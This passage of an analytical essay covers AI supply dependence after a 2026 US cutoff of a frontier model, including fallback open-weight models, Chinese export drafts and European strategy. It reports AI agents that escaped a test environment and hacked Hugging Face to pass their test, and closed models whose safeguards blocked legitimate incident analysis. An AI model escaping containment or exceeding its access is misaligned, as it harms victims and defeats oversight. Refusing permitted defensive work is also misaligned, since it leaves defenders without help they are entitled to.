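A fallback model from another American company helps if Anthropic causes the loss of access, but not if the US government does. Gordon reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber security, which would have left it dependent on the same government. American measures have also cut people off from ordinary software. The French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned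 in 2025, has lost access to American digital services.

Most users of a large open-weight model will still need someone else to host it, because running one takes a lot of hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3.

### What users noticed

In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, written with a colleague days after the cutoff, Grimm calls Opus 4.8 "painful to use" after Fable 5, even for tasks where it had seemed helpful before. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so people got used to it quickly. But Opus 4.8 was no worse on June 13 than on June 8, so someone who went back to it could still do the same work as fast as they had the week before.

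Grimm also gives an economic reason for wanting the best model. In legal work, trading and job applications, slightly better performance can bring a much larger reward. A nearly equal model is therefore a poor substitute, but only if a competitor still has the better one, and hardly anyone had it in June.

Other users were satisfied with less capable models. Fortune (2026) describes an American named Krikorian who used GLM-5.2 for his calendar, documents and email. In July he moved many everyday tasks to Kimi K3 within days of its release and found it "snappier" than Fable. Fable 5 was back on sale by then, so he could have chosen it instead. Such tasks are short and easy, and models several months apart can do them about equally well.

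Some people prefer an older model for hard work too. A security specialist named Krell told SC Media that he still uses Opus 4.6 because the safeguards on newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis.

### When the better model refuses

Hugging Face ran into the same problem during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved between its computer clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later announced that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test environment. Sherman (2026) explains in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the agents were looking for information that would help them pass the test.

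Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff investigated the incident. They asked leading closed models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company, and did in hours what they say would usually take days.

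GLM-5.2 was the better tool here because it did the work, but that is little evidence that it understands attacks better than Fable. Hugging Face also had chips and AI specialists available, and it hosts open models, so it benefits when people see their value. It advises choosing a model that runs on your own machines and vetting it before an attack, which still seems sound for any organisation that can afford it. A team without a vetted fallback has to test an unfamiliar model while the attacker is at work.

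A model's willingness to comply, which helped Hugging Face, also helps criminals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that developers shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities at all, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which is faster than hospitals can adapt.

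### What the usage figures show

Chinese models gained users in June and July, but they had already been gaining them for months, so the increase may not mean that the cutoff drove many customers to open-weight models. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese models handled 4.5 percent of business customers' tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 percent in every week from February 8, 2026. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token Usage* takes these figures from a CNBC investigation published on July 7, which found a weekly peak of 46 percent.

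Later in July, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) put the share among American companies at roughly 60 percent. That figure may not be comparable with CNBC's peak of 46 percent. One estimate cited by eWeek gives 63 percent for the first week of July, which is hard to reconcile with CNBC's number. Even if the share did rise, the cutoff may not be the cause, because Fable 5 had been in use for only three days and Chinese models were much cheaper both before and after the order.

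Token counts also exaggerate the shift. If Chinese models produced 60 percent of tokens at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price and American models produced the rest at Opus 4.8's, the Chinese models would account for only 17 percent of spending.

Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found a much smaller change among its customers. In July, 6.1 percent of those that spent money on AI paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5 percent in January, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. Start-ups have moved further. In a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their live work on open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski take that result from a letter lobbying against restrictions on such models.

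These figures show that many companies find open-weight models good enough for a large volume of work, but not how well a company that relied on Fable 5 managed without it.

### Whether China could stop the supply

In June and July 2026, China's commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including unreleased ones. Officials also considered treating leaks of such technology as a national security offence. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says officials had decided nothing. A widely discussed scheme to keep the most capable future models at home came from a round table of legal scholars, not from the government.

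The ministry published a milder draft on October 16 that would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) gives November 15 as the end of the comment period. The rules for a restricted model depend on how it reaches foreigners. The table is based on the ministry's answers in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a Chinese-language report by 谢 and 黄 (2026).

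| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| As weights that are already public | Exempt |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, so it needs a licence |

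The American order of June stopped foreigners from using a model whose weights never left the country. The Chinese draft does not restrict such remote use, but it controls the transfer of the technology itself. The easiest Chinese model for a foreign user to obtain is therefore one used remotely, which its developer can switch off.

The exemption protects copies people have already downloaded, but future releases depend on a licence that is automatic for now. Within a week of the draft, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered models and released them openly, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But the government now learns about an export beforehand and has a procedure it could tighten. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in the Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but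 is not doing so.

The strongest models are the most likely to face limits. In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, mentions thresholds such as training with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold with 2.8 trillion weights, and GLM-5.2 is far below it with 753 billion. The draft also restricts AI technology for finding software flaws, the capability foreign defenders would most want from a fallback.

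A developer's business decision to withhold its weights can end the supply as surely as export controls can. In May 2026, Alibaba offered Qwen 3.7 Max only as an online service, according to Kilo's *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*. The American company Meta turned to a closed model in April, and its licence for the earlier Llama 4 had already excluded companies based in the European Union. Kilo sells software that lets programmers switch between models, so it has a reason to emphasise such cases.

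### American pressure on Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July also led officials in Washington to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

Much of the industry objected. On July 22, an association of small technology companies sent the government a letter on behalf of 179 founders and firms. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it at first and were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. OpenAI's position is less clear than this suggests, because its president, Greg Brockman, had just told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that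 David Sacks accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to remove their open competition.

Sherman cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason not to ban Chinese models. He accepts that they could contain hidden flaws for a hostile government to exploit, but he says a ban in force that July would have left an American company with only the models that had refused to help it.

An American ban on Chinese models could also cut off users in other countries. Many of the companies that host these models are American, and so is Hugging Face, where people download the weights. A Dutch firm that used GLM-5.2 through an American host could lose it on the same day as an American firm. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them.

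### A downloaded model after a year

The table shows how far each fallback trails the frontier as a cutoff goes on. It starts from the estimates for June 2026 and assumes the frontier keeps moving. The last column also assumes that the user can still download each new open-weight model and that those models stay six months behind.

| Months since the cutoff | Lag with Opus 4.8 and no successor | Lag with GLM-5.2 and no successor | Lag with the newest open-weight model |
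|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 6 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 13 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 25 months | 30 months | 6 months |

Opus 4.8 is the better fallback for the first five months. After that, a series of models that starts out weaker but keeps improving is better, so in a long cutoff, a reliable source of new models matters more than the quality of the first substitute.

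A lag of 18 months is much more serious than one of six. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, a frontier model six months ahead of GLM-5.2 could handle tasks about three times as long. A year later, the newest frontier model could handle tasks 32 times as long as GLM-5.2 can.

### A floor under the fall

Woodward and Rogoyski say an organisation should have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus an open-weight model as a fallback. For important security work, it should regularly practise switching to the fallback. They also say governments should negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours, train specialists and keep up basic cyber security.

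By one estimate, a country could buy enough computing power to run open-weight models for its government and critical services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year. These figures are rough but far below the cost of competing at the frontier.

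The two authors call the result "a floor, not parity", because older models can do routine defensive work but attackers may have something better. They also think a poor country would gain more security today from fixing basic weaknesses than from training a model.

The plan calls for a supplier in each producing country, so many Western governments would have to buy from a Chinese company that they don't trust with sensitive data. Guarantees can also require concessions, as when the United Arab Emirates had to limit its cooperation with China to get American technology. In discussing satellite navigation, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such assurances are never fully credible, even between allies. A guarantee may make a cutoff less likely, but a country still needs the stored weights in case the guarantee fails.

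Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, want Europe to be able to build its own "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They compare this to Japan's position of having no nuclear weapons but having the industry and plutonium to make them. Europe would keep shared chips and data, teams that adapt open-weight models, and an agreed trigger for emergency work. This costs less than a complete European technology industry, which they say would take $300 billion and a decade. But the Fable 5 cutoff ended after 18 days, before such a programme could have produced much. The programme would help more in a year-long cutoff.

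### Making the United States depend on Europe

Barczentewicz would rather deter Washington from ordering a cutoff. He expects demand for AI computing to outgrow what the United States can supply. If American companies served many of their American customers from data centres in Europe, he argues, cutting Europe off would hurt those customers too. He thinks subsidies may be unnecessary if Europe grants permits and grid connections quickly.

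However, Washington could forbid Europeans to use a model while still letting American companies run it in Portuguese data centres for customers in Texas. A cutoff would hurt Americans only if the order also banned keeping the weights abroad, or if European governments retaliated by closing the data centres. The French AI and Digital Council agrees that hosting American computing gives Europe something to bargain with, but warns that this would not prevent a cutoff.

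The June order is mixed evidence. The US government went ahead with it even though American customers lost Fable 5 too, but officials may not have expected Anthropic to turn the model off for everyone. The harm to Americans may be one reason the order lasted only 18 days.

Grimm doubts that companies would build enough data centres. The European operators he and his colleague interviewed all said that nobody would build at scale without subsidies, partly because electricity is expensive. American companies also fear that Europe will impose fines, new taxes or new copyright rules once they have invested. And European governments might not stay united in a confrontation, because those in the east rely on American troops to deter Russia.

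Some American companies are building anyway. Kilo reports that Microsoft and its partner Nscale are expanding a Portuguese site from 12,600 advanced chips to more than 66,000. Barczentewicz says the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would cap permitting for larger projects at 12 months but give them no right to a grid connection, so a finished building could wait years for power.

### Building a European model

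The French AI and Digital Council wants Europe to develop its own frontier models. It proposes that public bodies favour European suppliers, that rules make it easier to move between services, and that governments reserve part of their computing for European research. It also sees a chance to recruit foreign researchers in the United States whom the June order had shut out of their employers' models.

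The European Union has begun to pay for some of the computing. In late July it invited bids for up to seven large sites with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, offering €10 billion and hoping for €20 billion more from others, according to Global Times' *Europe’s AI ‘awakening moment’* (2026). At Moonshot's minimum of 64 chips per copy, one site could run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3. The sites would go less far in training frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips, compared with 700,000 for all seven European sites at their minimum size.

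Grimm thinks a European model would fail commercially. Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence, but hasn't caught up with the leaders. Mistral's reported revenue is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's. In 2005, France and Germany tried to build a rival to Google called Quaero, but the project and its German offshoot had both ended by 2013. Making public bodies buy European could also leave them with worse answers and less secure software.

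This is a strong case against expecting profits, but a weaker one against a model that Europe treats as insurance, which doesn't need to make money. The question is then how much the insurance costs and whether something cheaper would do.

### The limits of the Galileo precedent

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is the best-known example of insurance against losing access. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI gives allies even more reason to build their own system than GPS did. AI companies answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government, so users have to worry about whether more than one party will keep its promises.

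Grimm sees less need for a copy, because Europe has depended on American software for decades and got good maps, email and search from it. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew rich by importing foreign technology, while Mexico, Brazil and Argentina held back their growth for much of the twentieth century by trying to replace imports with their own products.

The larger difficulty is that the cost of keeping up with the frontier grows every year. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a frontier training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and cite the cost growing 2.4 to 3.5 times a year. If Europe started at $1 billion and trained one model a year from 2027 to 2030, the four runs would cost between $23 billion and $60 billion. That is as much as a satellite system costs, and a 2031 run would cost more than any of the four. Growth may slow as power and money run short, but these sums leave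 out salaries and experiments.

Staying a year behind would be cheaper. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, each model would need about a third as much, and the four runs would cost $8 billion to $21 billion. But open-weight developers give away models that are about six months behind. Europe would be paying billions for models worse than those it can download, which would make sense only as protection in case those developers stop releasing them.
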